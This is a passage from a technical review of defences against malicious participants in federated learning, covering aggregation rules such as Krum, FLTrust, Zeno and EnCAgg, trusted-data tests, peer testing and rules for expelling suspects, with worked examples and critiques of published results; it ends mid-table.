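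The guarantee also requires that the typical distance between honest uploads and the true gradient, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f, be smaller than the true gradient's length. With five participants and one attacker, the factor is about 4.2, so honest uploads may typically deviate by up to 24 per cent of that length. With 100 participants and 20 attackers, the factor is about 36 and the limit falls below 3 per cent. Participants can reduce random variation by computing each gradient from more examples, but this does not reduce differences between participants' data. Krum may still work outside these limits, but the proof does not cover those cases.

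In the attack-free tests by Zhang and colleagues, Krum reached 73.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.0 for plain averaging. On the news data, Krum reached 52.9 per cent, barely better than guessing. Some of that loss probably comes from using one upload per round and discarding the other 19 or 49. Fang and colleagues found that Krum's error rate on MNIST stayed at 10 or 11 per cent under six attacks. Under a seventh, designed to make Krum select a malicious upload, the error rate was 90 per cent, the same as guessing among ten digits.

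### Suspicious similarity and suspicious signs

FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, reverses Krum's reasoning. If one party controls several accounts and uses them all for the same purpose, their uploads will probably look alike, so the coordinator treats close agreement as a warning. It measures agreement by cosine similarity,

cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) = (Δᵢ · Δⱼ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δⱼ‖)

which is 1 for uploads that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. This suits Sybil identities, which can otherwise manufacture the majority that Krum and the median depend on.

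FoolsGold depends on honest uploads differing from one another, and in the five-upload example they barely do. Every pair of honest uploads has a similarity above 0.96, while the attacker's similarity to each of them is below −0.98. A coordinator looking for suspicious agreement would suspect the four honest participants and clear the attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. The example exaggerates the problem because its uploads have only two parameters, and uploads with millions of values agree much less closely, but the method still depends on honest uploads being different. Non-IID data, which hurt the other methods, therefore help FoolsGold by making honest uploads less alike. In the MNIST tests by Fang and colleagues, FoolsGold had an error rate of 9 per cent without an attack, 12 per cent when attackers swapped labels, and 37 per cent under the Trim attack, in which attackers can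 craft each upload individually.

*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) considers attacks that the distances between uploads can't reveal. In one, called Little Is Enough, the attacker sends something close to an honest upload but shifted slightly against the direction in which the honest participants are moving. Xu and colleagues found that the signs of the values, positive or negative, can reveal such an upload. Their method, SignGuard, combines several filters based on sign, length and similarity statistics, and averages only the uploads that pass them all.

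Comparing the signs of uploaded values can expose an attack that comparing distances misses. Suppose an upload has 1,000 values that, among honest participants, average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two honest uploads are typically 2.24 apart. An attacker takes an honest upload and subtracts 0.02 from every value, which reverses the average from 0.01 to −0.01. Its distance to another honest upload grows to only about 2.32, a 4 per cent increase that is too small for a distance test to detect. But if the values follow a bell curve, the share of positive ones drops from about 58 per cent to 42 per cent, far more than chance would explain with 1,000 values.

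In a real network, some parameters are rising and others falling, so an attacker could push as many values up as down and leave the sign count unchanged. That is one reason to use the other statistics as well. SignGuard tolerates large distances between honest uploads, but it still needs them to have a similar balance of signs, so an honest participant whose unusual data shift that balance could look much like an attacker.

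### AUROR and the attacker who poisons less

The methods described so far mostly decide what enters the average in one round. In *AUROR* (2016), Shen, Tople and Saxena proposed a system that identifies malicious participants and removes everything they contributed. They divided the 60,000 MNIST training images equally among 30 participants. Each malicious participant filled its dataset with copies of one digit labelled as another, to make the shared model misread the first digit as the second. When 20 per cent of participants did this, the model made that error 91 per cent of the time, averaged over all pairs of digits.

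The coordinator in AUROR collects uploads during the first 10 epochs and examines them one coordinate at a time. For each coordinate, it sorts the 30 participants into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each value to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. If the centres end up far apart, the coordinate counts as indicative, meaning that poisoning may have affected it, and the participants in the smaller group are suspects there. The coordinator marks anyone who is a suspect on more than half of the indicative coordinates as malicious and trains the model again without them.

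Honest participants can look suspicious on a few coordinates by chance, so AUROR flags only those who look suspicious on many. When attackers tried to get sevens classified as eights, AUROR found 64 indicative coordinates, all in the network's last layer. Two honest participants fell into the smaller, suspect group, but on only three of the 64. The margin was narrower in one test with German traffic signs, where two honest participants were suspects on two of nine coordinates.

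AUROR detected every attacker in both digit and traffic-sign recognition when attackers made up 10 to 30 per cent of participants. Once it removed them, the attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and overall accuracy was at most 3 percentage points lower than in a run without attackers. These results are strong, but the attackers made no effort to avoid detection.

Shen and colleagues also tested attackers who poisoned only part of their data, so that their uploads stayed closer to honest ones. The attackers wanted the model to read fives as threes:

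| Malicious participants | Share of their data poisoned | Attackers detected | Fives read as threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 33% | 21% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 21% |
| 20% | 14% | 0% | 34% |
| 20% | 18% | 100% | 38% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 14% | 74% | 54% |
| 30% | 20% | 100% | 68% |

The last column seems to describe the model before the coordinator removes anybody, because removal brought the success rate below 5 per cent in the main tests. In the row with 0 per cent detection, the coordinator had nobody to remove, so the success rate stayed at 34 per cent.

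Shen and colleagues conclude that attackers who evade detection can no longer achieve their goal, and that AUROR is therefore robust against evasion. They are right that evasion weakens the attack. An attacker who could expect 91 per cent success with fully poisoned data achieves much less while evading detection, although that figure is an average over all digit pairs and may not hold for fives and threes.

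But the table doesn't support the stronger claim. With 20 per cent of participants malicious, reducing the poisoned share of their data from 18 to 14 per cent cut detection from 100 per cent to zero and lowered the attack's success rate by only 4 points. With 10 per cent malicious, reducing the share from 20 to 14 per cent didn't lower the success rate. Six participants with 280 mislabelled images each, 2.8 per cent of the whole training set, caused the model to misread a third of all fives, and none of them was caught. Overall accuracy fell by 3 points, which a coordinator could easily put down to chance.

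Whether a third is enough depends on what the attacker wants. Shen and colleagues give the example of spammers who corrupt a spam filter, and a spammer would be happy to get one message in three through. In their traffic-sign test, attackers who made up 20 per cent of participants and poisoned half their data escaped detection two times out of three, and the model misclassified 31 per cent of bicycle-crossing signs as wild-animal signs, which would be a serious fault in a car. AUROR limits what a careful attacker can achieve, but not enough to make the attack a failure.

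Shen and colleagues gave every participant an equal share of the data and didn't test non-IID data, on which AUROR would probably do worse. An honest participant who holds mostly one kind of image will upload unusual values in the last layer, which contained all the indicative coordinates. Shen and colleagues also set the threshold for "far apart" separately for each dataset, at 0.02 for digits and 0.0045 for traffic signs, and a coordinator that never sees the data has no obvious way to choose it.

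### Learning how much honest uploads vary

In *GShield*, Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) try to learn the normal variation instead of assuming it is small. Training begins with safe rounds, in which they assume nobody attacks. In each round, the coordinator computes cosine similarities from the last layer of every upload and uses k-means to form two groups. It treats the larger, denser group as typical, updates the model from that group alone, and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarity scores within it.

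Once the safe rounds are over, each new upload receives a similarity score simᵢ, and the coordinator computes

dᵢ = |simᵢ − μ| / σ

The test accepts an upload only if dᵢ is below a threshold. If honest participants vary widely because their data differ, σ is large and the test becomes more lenient. This is a sensible way to handle non-IID data, at least for variation within the typical group. Participants outside that group during the safe rounds don't count towards the baseline, so the test may continue to reject them later. Even typical participants raise some false alarms. With a threshold of 1.96 and scores that follow a bell curve, about 5 per cent of honest uploads would fail, or roughly one per round of 25 uploads.

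The experiments used 50 participants with non-IID data, half of whom contributed in each round. Malicious participants relabelled one class as another, and the main measure was how much of that class the finished model still recognised. The results for five safe rounds and 25 per cent malicious participants show how much depends on the dataset:

| Dataset | GShield | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
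|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet traffic | 76.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Fashion photographs | 92.3% | 80.5% | 88.8% | 83.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 97.9% | 86.8% | 85.0% | 85.7% |

The gap on darknet traffic is very large, but the results there are also erratic. Krum retained 36 per cent of the attacked class when 5 per cent of participants were malicious and 60 per cent when 10 per cent were, which is hard to explain unless results vary a great deal between runs. On the fashion photographs, GShield's advantage over the trimmed mean was only 3.5 points. Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested no attack other than relabelling, so we can't infer from their results how GShield would handle an attacker who edits uploads directly to imitate honest ones.

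The GShield paper describes the method as working without clean data or prior knowledge of the attackers, but knowing that certain rounds are safe is a form of prior knowledge. In the experiments, attackers joined only after those rounds had ended. Hospitals that know each other might be able to keep attackers out until then, but a group open to strangers can't, and an attacker present from the start would help set the standard by which the coordinator later judges it. The baseline may also become outdated, since uploads change as the model learns and GShield doesn't update μ and σ after the safe rounds.

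### Trusting a few participants instead of the majority

Zhang and colleagues object to splitting uploads into exactly two groups. If nobody attacks in a round, k-means still produces two groups and the coordinator throws honest uploads away. If attackers outnumber honest participants, the coordinator keeps the malicious group. Attackers can exploit both problems by attacking in only some rounds.

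Their method, EnCAgg, requires the coordinator to know at least two participants who are certainly honest. It works in four steps:

1. The coordinator reduces each upload to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the uploads of that round differ most. The aim is to make a coordinated deviation easier to see.
2. It groups the resulting points by density. Points with enough neighbours within a radius ε form a group, there can be any number of groups, and isolated points stay outside. The coordinator sets ε from the distances between the known honest participants, so it adapts to each round.
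3. It keeps the group that contains or lies nearest to the known participants and discards members more than 3ε from all of them. It also keeps the isolated points for now, because they may be honest participants with unusual data.
4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group, and the coordinator repeats the grouping. Isolated uploads that now connect to the group are accepted, and the rest are rejected. The coordinator then averages the accepted uploads in full and leaves out the artificial points.

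The last step addresses the honest outlier that Krum ranked worst. In the five-upload example with ε = 0.15 and a minimum of three points per group, (1.0, 0.7) is isolated because its nearest neighbour, (1.1, 0.9), is 0.22 away. An artificial point at (1.05, 0.8) lies 0.11 from both and connects them. However, adding this point can also let an attacker into the group. If the malicious upload is the subtle (0.9, 0.6) instead of (−3, −3), it lies 0.14 from the honest outlier and joins the group through it. It also passes the distance limit of 3ε = 0.45, since it is 0.41 from (1.0, 1.0).

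On CIFAR-10 with 20 participants, 10 per cent of them using the Little Is Enough attack, EnCAgg kept accuracy at 81.0 per cent. FLGuardian, another clustering defence, reached 80.4 per cent, Krum 73.3, the trimmed mean 36.2 and the median 31.9. With up to 60 per cent malicious, EnCAgg still reached 80.7 per cent, while every other method was near 20 per cent or lower. Malicious participants could behave honestly in any round, so 10 and 60 per cent are the largest shares that could have attacked at once.

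Zhang and colleagues also tested EnCAgg against an attacker who knows the method and hides malicious changes in directions that the two-number summary leaves out. With 60 per cent of participants malicious, accuracy was 94.7 per cent under EnCAgg and between 69 and 77 per cent under the other defences. This is encouraging, though the same researchers designed both the defence and the attack.

EnCAgg survives a malicious majority because it uses known honest participants to determine which group to trust. Rules such as Krum and the median have no such help, so it isn't surprising that EnCAgg beats them. A fairer comparison would be with averaging only the known participants' uploads, which no attacker could influence. Zhang and colleagues didn't include this among their seven baselines, so it's hard to say how much the rest of the method adds when attackers are numerous. When they tested the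 parts separately on the news data with 10 per cent malicious participants, removing the artificial points lowered performance by only about 0.1 points, and removing the reduction to two numbers lowered it by about 0.7.

The news data are also the best evidence on non-IID participants, because people read different things. With no attackers, EnCAgg scored 65.2 on these data, matching plain averaging, so it apparently discarded little useful information. With 80 per cent of participants malicious, it still scored 62.3.

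### Whether the old rules are enough

Fang and colleagues think researchers should stop inventing aggregation rules, because new attacks keep defeating them and many require clean data that a coordinator seldom has. In their view, the median and the trimmed mean are weak mainly because honest uploads vary. Their method, FoundationFL, reduces that variety before applying one of these older rules.

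The coordinator builds two artificial extremes, one from the largest value of every parameter in the round and one from the smallest. It measures each upload's distance from the nearer extreme and selects the upload with the greatest distance. It then adds copies of that upload to the pool, by default half as many as there are participants, and takes the median or trimmed mean of the enlarged pool. With 100 participants, it adds 50 copies, making a pool of 150 uploads.

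In experiments on MNIST with 20 per cent malicious participants, this kept error rates between 5 and 7 per cent under all seven standard attacks, including the Trim attack, which had raised the error rate to 23 per cent with the median and 27 per cent with the trimmed mean. When each participant held images of only four of the ten digits, the highest error rate was 11 per cent with the median and 9 per cent with the trimmed mean. If those results hold up elsewhere, the extra copies are a much simpler way to handle non-IID data than safe rounds or artificial bridges.

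However, the copies FoundationFL adds can distort a small round. In the five-upload example, the extremes are (1.1, 1.1) and (−3, −3), and the upload whose nearer extreme is furthest away is the honest outlier (1.0, 0.7). Adding two copies of it moves the median from (1.0, 0.9) to (1.0, 0.7), further from the honest average. The new median is the outlier's own upload, which Krum would have ignored.

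A malicious upload can also be selected. When Fang and colleagues updated the model with the selected upload alone, the attack designed against Krum raised the error rate to 91 per cent, so the median or trimmed mean is still needed for protection. If 20 of 100 participants are malicious and a malicious upload is selected, 70 of the 150 uploads in the pool are malicious, just under half. With more than 25 malicious participants, malicious uploads would in that case be the majority. Fang and colleagues report error rates of at most 12 per cent even with 45 per cent of participants malicious, so in the attacks they tried, the selected upload must rarely have been both malicious and very harmful.

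An attacker could aim for that combination. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every participant's upload, but not the copies, because those exist only on the coordinator's server. But a fixed formula determines the copies from the uploads, so the attacker could calculate them and adjust its own upload until it is the one selected. Their proof that training converges doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the coordinator generates the additional uploads from clean data, whereas the method they tested copies a participant's upload. FoundationFL ends with an established median, but choosing one upload and adding 50 copies of it is new, so the method is arguably a new aggregation rule itself.

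## Can the coordinator test an upload on data it trusts?

If the coordinator can only compare uploads with one another, a large enough group of attackers can make malicious uploads look normal. Trusted data, a small clean dataset that the coordinator collects itself, provide a reference that no participant controls. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) say in *FLTrust* that collecting such a dataset is often affordable. For example, Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to produce data for next-word prediction, and a company training a digit recogniser could pay people to label 100 images.

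The coordinator can train the model on the trusted data and check whether each upload points in the same direction as the resulting update. It can also test each upload on the trusted data, as the firewall does, to see whether it makes the model better or worse.

### Comparing directions

In FLTrust, the coordinator trains the current model on its trusted data as a participant would, which gives it an update of its own, Δ₀. It scores each upload by cosine similarity to Δ₀ and sets negative scores to zero:

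sₖ = max(0, cos(Δₖ, Δ₀))

It then rescales every upload to the length of Δ₀ and takes a weighted average:

Δ = Σₖ sₖ · (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δₖ‖) · Δₖ / Σₖ sₖ

Suppose Δ₀ is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. An honest participant uploads (1.0, 1.0) and a malicious one uploads (−3, −3). Their similarities to Δ₀ are 0.99 and −0.99. The second upload gets a weight of zero, so the model moves by (0.71, 0.71), the honest upload shortened to length 1. If the coordinator kept the negative score, the weights would sum to zero and it would have to divide by that sum. When Cao and colleagues kept negative scores, the error rate on handwritten digits rose from 5 to 28 per cent without an attack, and to about 90 per cent under most attacks.

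The attacker does better by sending (3, −1), which partly agrees with Δ₀. This upload scores 0.57, and rescaling shortens it to (0.95, −0.32). The weighted average is then (0.80, 0.33), so the attacker has halved the progress on the second parameter. Plain averaging would have given (2.0, 0).

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 trusted examples and 20 per cent of participants malicious. On non-IID handwritten digits, the error rate was 5 or 6 per cent under every attack, compared with 4 per cent for plain averaging without attackers. On CIFAR-10 it was 18 to 20 per cent, compared with 16. The Trim attack raised the CIFAR-10 error rate to 72 per cent when the trimmed mean was used instead of FLTrust, and to 75 per cent when the median was used. Cao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust, which withstood it until between 40 and 60 per cent of participants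 were malicious, depending on the dataset.

They included a model trained only on the data the coordinator already trusted, a comparison missing from the EnCAgg tests. That model had an error rate of 21 per cent on the digits, so the participants' uploads were clearly useful even though some participants were attackers.

FLTrust's proof covers any number of malicious participants, but it assumes a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks don't have. Its error bound also grows with the number of parameters and shrinks only as the trusted dataset grows, so it guarantees very little for a large network and 100 trusted examples. The evidence for using FLTrust on neural networks therefore comes from experiments.

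### Applying the upload and measuring the change

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, use a test run. The coordinator takes an uploaded gradient u, applies it to a copy of the model and computes

score(u) = L(x) − L(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where L is the average loss on a few trusted examples, x the current parameters, γ the learning rate and ρ a small constant. Suppose the loss is 2.300 and an upload of length 2 lowers it to 2.280. With ρ = 0.0005, the value they used, the length penalty is 0.002 and the score is 0.018. The same gradient with its sign reversed would raise the loss to about 2.320 and score −0.022. The penalty favours short uploads because they do less harm if the test is wrong.

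The coordinator ranks the uploads, discards the b lowest and averages the rest. It picks the test examples only after all uploads have arrived, so an attacker can't tailor an upload to those examples.

Xie and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 20 machines, of which 8 or 12 were faulty. When 12 machines sent reversed gradients, training diverged under plain averaging, the median and Krum, as expected with a faulty majority. Zeno was the only rule they tested that prevented this. In principle, Zeno needs only one honest machine, but b, the number of uploads it discards each round, must be at least the number of faulty machines. A coordinator that sets b to 12 as a precaution discards 12 honest uploads in every round without an attack. Even among honest participants someone ranks last, so a low rank is poor evidence for expelling anyone.

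In rejection by error rate, the coordinator aggregates the round's uploads with and without each one, tests both results on its trusted data, and rejects the upload if including it raises the error. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *FedGraM*, tested this rule on CIFAR-10 with 500 participants, 50 of them active per round. Under three attacks, accuracy was 71 to 74 per cent with 5 per cent of participants malicious, and 70, 62 and 49 per cent with 15 per cent malicious. Cao and colleagues also note that the rule was ineffective in many cases in earlier experiments.

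### How small a drop can a test detect?

A test on a limited number of examples gives only an estimate of accuracy. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 random examples has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or 0.95 percentage points. A drop of one point is therefore hard to tell from chance. If the coordinator uses different examples before and after applying the upload, both measurements vary and the standard error of the difference is 1.34 points. The firewall's one-branch check has the same problem, whatever it saves in computation.

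Quadrupling the number of examples only halves the standard error. The coordinator needs 14,400 examples to reduce it to 0.25 points, so testing 50 uploads requires classifying 720,000 images per round. That would take over four hours at the 47 frames per second of the firewall's full network. Somebody also has to collect and label the images, which is harder if the participants are hospitals that collaborated because each had too few images.

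The coordinator can judge an upload much more reliably if it tests the model on the same examples before and after applying it. Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 examples right before the upload and 890 after it. If only 12 answers changed, 11 of them for the worse, that is strong evidence of harm. An upload whose changes were equally likely to help or hurt would do at least that badly about 3 times in 1,000, which could still cause many false alarms over a long training run. But if 100 answers changed, 55 for the worse and 45 for the better, a drop of at least ten would happen by chance nearly one time in five. A pseudo-gradient from many local steps will usually change more answers than a single gradient, so its effect is harder to judge.

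Loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it also reflects confidence. If the probability that a model gives to the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.8, accuracy stays the same, but the usual loss, −ln p, rises from 0.105 to 0.223. The organisers of open training runs also score uploads by their effect on loss.

This helps explain how Zeno could work with four test examples per round. It scored uploads by loss, tested them all on the same examples, and needed only a rough ranking because it discarded many uploads anyway. The faults in its experiments were also crude. A careful attacker's upload that does only slightly worse than an honest one would be much harder to rank on four examples, and a backdoor would hardly affect the score.

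Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on 100 examples separated honest from malicious models poorly, particularly early in training. Their alternative needs one example per class. The coordinator runs these examples through each uploaded model, leaving out the final, decision-making layers, to turn each example into a vector called an embedding. It scales the embeddings to length 1 and puts the cosine similarities between them in a table, the Gram matrix. A model that separates the classes well has low similarities between different classes, which give its matrix a small norm, so the coordinator discards the 30 per cent of models with the largest norms. With ten classes, the norm is about 3.2 if all the embeddings are perpendicular and 10 if they are identical.

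On CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent of participants malicious, FedGraM kept accuracy between 72.6 and 73.9 per cent under the three attacks that had weakened rejection by error rate, which is a strong result from ten examples. But its score leaves out the decision layers, so an attacker who trains honestly and then edits only those layers would score the same as an honest participant. In AUROR's digit experiment, every value that distinguished the attackers was in the last layer. FedGraM also discards 15 of 50 uploads in a round with no attackers.

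### When trusted data differ from participants' data

All these tests assume that what helps on the trusted data also helps on the participants' data. That may not hold if the trusted data comes from Google's employees, who probably type differently from its other users. If a coordinator's medical images include no cases of a rare disease, an upload from the one hospital that treats it will show no benefit in the test and may look harmful.

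Cao and colleagues measured how much mismatch FLTrust can take. They kept the trusted dataset at about 100 examples but drew a growing share from a single class, where an even split would be 10 per cent. The table gives error rates without an attack and, after the slash, under the most damaging attack they tried:

| Share from one class | Handwritten digits | Fashion photographs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
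| 10% | 5% / 6% | 11% / 14% | 18% / 20% |
| 40% | 6% / 8% | 12% / 16% | 18% / 27% |
| 60% | 8% / 13% | 15% / 90% | 21% / 68% |
| 80% | 11% / 90% | 16% / 90% | 90% / 90% |

FLTrust tolerated moderate bias in the trusted data well, but in some cases bias did little damage until somebody attacked. When 60 per cent of the trusted fashion photographs came from one class, the error rate without an attack was only 4 percentage points higher than with an even split, but an attack raised it to 90 per cent, no better than guessing. A coordinator could run such a system without noticing that it had lost its protection.

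In GuardFed, Li and colleagues extend a small clean dataset with synthetic examples and train a reference model on the result. They score each upload by how far it departs from the reference model and by how equally it treats different groups of people on the clean data. The synthetic examples probably can't supply kinds of cases that were missing from the generator's training data.

The coordinator could also ask participants to contribute examples, as Wu and colleagues suggest. These would resemble the participants' own data, but some might come from attackers. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if its trusted data are poisoned.

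### Letting participants do the testing

Participants hold the most representative test data. In *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) have participants test one another's uploads on their own data, without sharing it. In their standard set-up, the coordinator randomly divides 50 uploads into ten groups of five, averages each group and sends each average to three participants who did not contribute to it. These testers report whether the averaged model classifies each class of data correctly. They answer yes or no because a malicious tester asked for a count could claim an enormous number of correct classifications.

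The coordinator reduces a group's weight according to the number of testers, r, who report a problem. If e testers examine the group and r is at least 1, the weight is

c = max(0, v · (1 − 4(r − 1)² / (e − 2)²))

where v is the weight after a single report. With three testers and v = 0.5, one report halves the group's weight and two remove it. In an experiment with ten groups, one of them poisoned, one report cut the attack's success rate to about 15 per cent and two cut it to 10 per cent. Reducing the weight only to 0.75 did not stop the attack.

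For non-IID data, participants tell the coordinator which classes they have enough examples to test, and the coordinator assigns tests accordingly. An upload from a hospital that treats a rare disease can then be tested by other hospitals that treat it, if there are any. But the coordinator learns which classes each participant holds, which hospitals may not want to disclose.

The scheme also depends on honest testers. An attack gets through if all three testers of a poisoned group are malicious. Zhao and colleagues put the probability of this at 0.03 per cent when 10 of 100 participants are malicious. By the same reasoning, it would be roughly 20 per cent if 60 were malicious. Malicious testers can also get an honest group removed, since this takes only two false reports. If 30 of 100 participants were malicious, more than a fifth of honest groups would have at least two malicious testers.

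Testing groups instead of single uploads reduces communication and reveals less about each participant. Zhao and colleagues also add random noise to the averages for privacy, and found that small amounts did not noticeably affect accuracy. But larger groups make a poisoned upload harder to detect, and when the coordinator penalises a group, it also penalises the honest members. For a 3.67 MB network, sending ten averages three times each took 110 MB per round, and this amount grows in proportion to the size of the model.

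Researchers still use peer testing. *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (2025), a case study on aircraft engines, weights each participant's model by its performance on other participants' validation data. The testers report the loss, which is more informative than a yes-or-no answer but easier for a dishonest tester to exploit.

### Training on the trusted data as well

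In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) use trusted data that differ considerably from the participants' data. The participants trained on handwritten characters (EMNIST) or photographs (CIFAR-10). The coordinator had 900 examples for each task. For EMNIST these were characters in a cursive computer font, and for CIFAR-10 they were photographs from another collection, with no examples of frogs, one of the ten classes. Training on these examples alone gave about 22 per cent accuracy on each task.

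In each round, the coordinator scores the uploads and discards the lowest-scoring half. It takes the geometric median of the rest, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them, and limits the length of the resulting change. It then trains the model for ten steps on its own data, a process called server learning.

The score approximates Zeno's without a separate test run for each upload:

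score(Δ) = −Δ · ∇L₀ − ρ‖Δ‖²

Here ∇L₀ is the gradient on the coordinator's data. The first term estimates how much the upload lowers the loss. It is large when the upload is long and points the same way as the coordinator's own update, so this test is similar to FLTrust's comparison of directions. In the earlier example, let −∇L₀ be (0.8, 0.6). The first term is 1.4 for the honest upload (1.0, 1.0) and 1.8 for the malicious upload (3, −1), so the malicious upload ranks higher. With the default ρ = 0.1, the length penalty lowers the scores to 1.2 and 0.8, and the honest upload ranks first.

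Mai and colleagues simulated 450 participants for EMNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, with 20 active per round. Half of the attackers reversed their uploads and rescaled them by random factors, and the other half trained on shifted labels. These are the accuracies for the more uneven of the two data distributions they tried, with server learning at a weight of 0.1:

| Dataset and method | No attackers | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
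|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, geometric median only | 85.0% | 81.5% | 4.8% |
| EMNIST, with filtering | 84.1% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| EMNIST, with server learning | 84.9% | 81.7% | 7.8% |
| EMNIST, with both | 83.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, geometric median only | 71.4% | 61.4% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, with filtering | 67.4% | 52.0% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, with server learning | 71.1% | 61.5% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, with both | 67.8% | 64.7% | 44.6% |

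Filtering alone made training worse when 30 per cent of participants were malicious. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the filter discarding honest uploads that the geometric median could have used, since it can cope with a malicious minority. Server learning alone made little difference. Combining filtering with server learning allowed training to succeed with a malicious majority, although the coordinator's data were far too poor to train a good model by themselves. If 12 of 20 uploads are malicious and the filter ranks them perfectly, discarding ten leaves eight honest uploads and two malicious ones, which the geometric median can handle.

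These results are good evidence against the objection that trusted data must closely match the participants' data, at least for simple attacks. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who knows the score and designs an upload to pass it. The weight given to server learning also matters more than the table shows. On the less uneven version of EMNIST, with 60 per cent of participants malicious, accuracy with both methods was 21 per cent at a weight of 0.05 and 75 per cent at 0.1.

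They also tried a filter that rejected every upload pointing away from the coordinator's own gradient. On the same version of EMNIST, one setting reduced accuracy to 61 per cent even without any attackers. The model had reached a point where the coordinator's data could not improve it further, and the filter then rejected the uploads that could have. Discarding a fixed half of the uploads avoids this because some are always accepted, but with enough attackers, some of those will be malicious.

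### One upload or the whole average

Testing each upload alone shows whose upload did the damage, which the coordinator needs to know to exclude or reward anyone. It also makes the damage easier to detect, because averaging dilutes each upload's effect. Suppose a malicious upload would lower accuracy by 10 points if applied alone. Averaged across 50 equally weighted participants, it might lower accuracy by only about 0.2 points, far below the sampling error of a test on 1,000 examples. Rejection by error rate depends on detecting differences this small, because it compares averages that differ by a single upload.

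But an upload that looks bad alone may be useful in the average. A participant who holds images of only two digits may, after many local steps, return a model that no longer recognises the other eight. Tested alone on all ten digits, the model could score as low as 20 per cent. Averaged with models from participants who hold the other digits, it contributes what it learned about its two. Testing uploads individually is therefore safest when participants have similar data or take few local steps, and when the coordinator has the resources to test each upload.

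Testing the average takes one run per round and measures the change the coordinator is about to make. It suits non-IID data better, and under secure aggregation it is the only one of the two tests the coordinator can run. It can also reveal slow damage if the coordinator compares the current model with one from many rounds earlier, since drops of 0.2 points per round add up to 4 points after 20 rounds.

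When the average fails, though, the coordinator doesn't know which upload is responsible. If it discards the whole round, one attacker who sends an obviously harmful upload every time can stop training. If it can see individual uploads, it can search for the harmful one by averaging half of them, testing the result and continuing with whichever half contains the problem. This finds one attacker among 64 participants in six further tests instead of 64, and the attacker's share of the average doubles at each step, which makes the damage easier to see. With several attackers, both halves may fail, and the search can need nearly as many tests as checking every upload separately.

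## When should a suspect be slowed, quarantined or expelled?

Testing uploads one at a time shows who sent a bad one, but that alone doesn't justify expelling the sender, because wrongly expelling a participant does far more harm than wrongly dropping an upload.

Suppose 5 of a group's 100 participants are malicious. The coordinator's check catches 90 per cent of malicious uploads and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. If the coordinator expelled everyone flagged in one round, it would expel slightly more honest participants than malicious ones, on average 4.75 against 4.5.

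### Waiting for repeated flags

The coordinator can do much better by waiting for several flags. If errors in different rounds are independent, the probability that a participant collects at least three flags in five rounds is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where p is the probability of a flag in one round. For a malicious participant p is 0.9 and P is 0.991. For an honest one p is 0.05 and P is about 0.0012. The coordinator therefore catches 4.96 of the 5 attackers and wrongly flags only 0.11 of the 95 honest participants. AUROR's rule, which requires suspicion on more than half of the indicative coordinates, relies on similar reasoning.

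Even at this low error rate, about 20 of the 95 honest participants would collect three flags in at least one of the 200 five-round blocks in a 1,000-round run. Requiring seven flags in ten rounds almost eliminates these mistakes and still catches 98.7 per cent of attackers in any ten rounds, but an attacker then stays for at least seven rounds instead of three. To limit the damage in the meantime, the coordinator can drop each flagged upload as it arrives and decide about the sender later.

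An attacker who knows the rule can limit its attacks to two rounds out of every five. It then reaches three flags only if one of its honest rounds triggers a false alarm, and would last about 43 rounds on average.

The bigger problem is that errors often aren't independent. An honest participant whose data are unusual in one round will have unusual data in the next. More rounds average out random errors, but they can't correct a test that consistently misjudges a participant's data. Suppose 90 of the honest participants trigger a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, and the other five, whose data are unusual, do so 77 per cent of the time. The average false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent, but the three-flag rule now catches 4.96 malicious participants and 4.58 honest ones, which is hardly better than acting after one round. Requiring seven flags in ten rounds would still catch about four of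 the five unusual participants.

### Adding up what a participant has sent

Counting flags also ignores uploads that narrowly pass. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add up each participant's gradients over a window of rounds instead. The coordinator picks a reference sum B_med that lies within a distance τ of more than half of all the sums, and permanently removes participant k if

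‖Bₖ − B_med‖ > 2τ

where Bₖ is the participant's own sum. The coordinator does this for a short and a long window, each with its own τ, and a participant has to pass both tests.

The sums reveal attacks that are too small to see in a single round. Random errors partly cancel, so over t rounds an honest sum drifts in proportion to √t, while a steady malicious push grows in proportion to t. If honest uploads vary by 1 unit and an attacker pushes by 0.3 units, the push will go unnoticed in one round. After 100 rounds, the honest drift is about 10 units and the malicious push is 30.

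Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested this safeguard on CIFAR-10 with ten participants, four of them malicious. Training on honest gradients alone gave 91.7 per cent accuracy. Four attackers exceed what Krum can tolerate, so its column shows results with three:

| Attack | Safeguard | Median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
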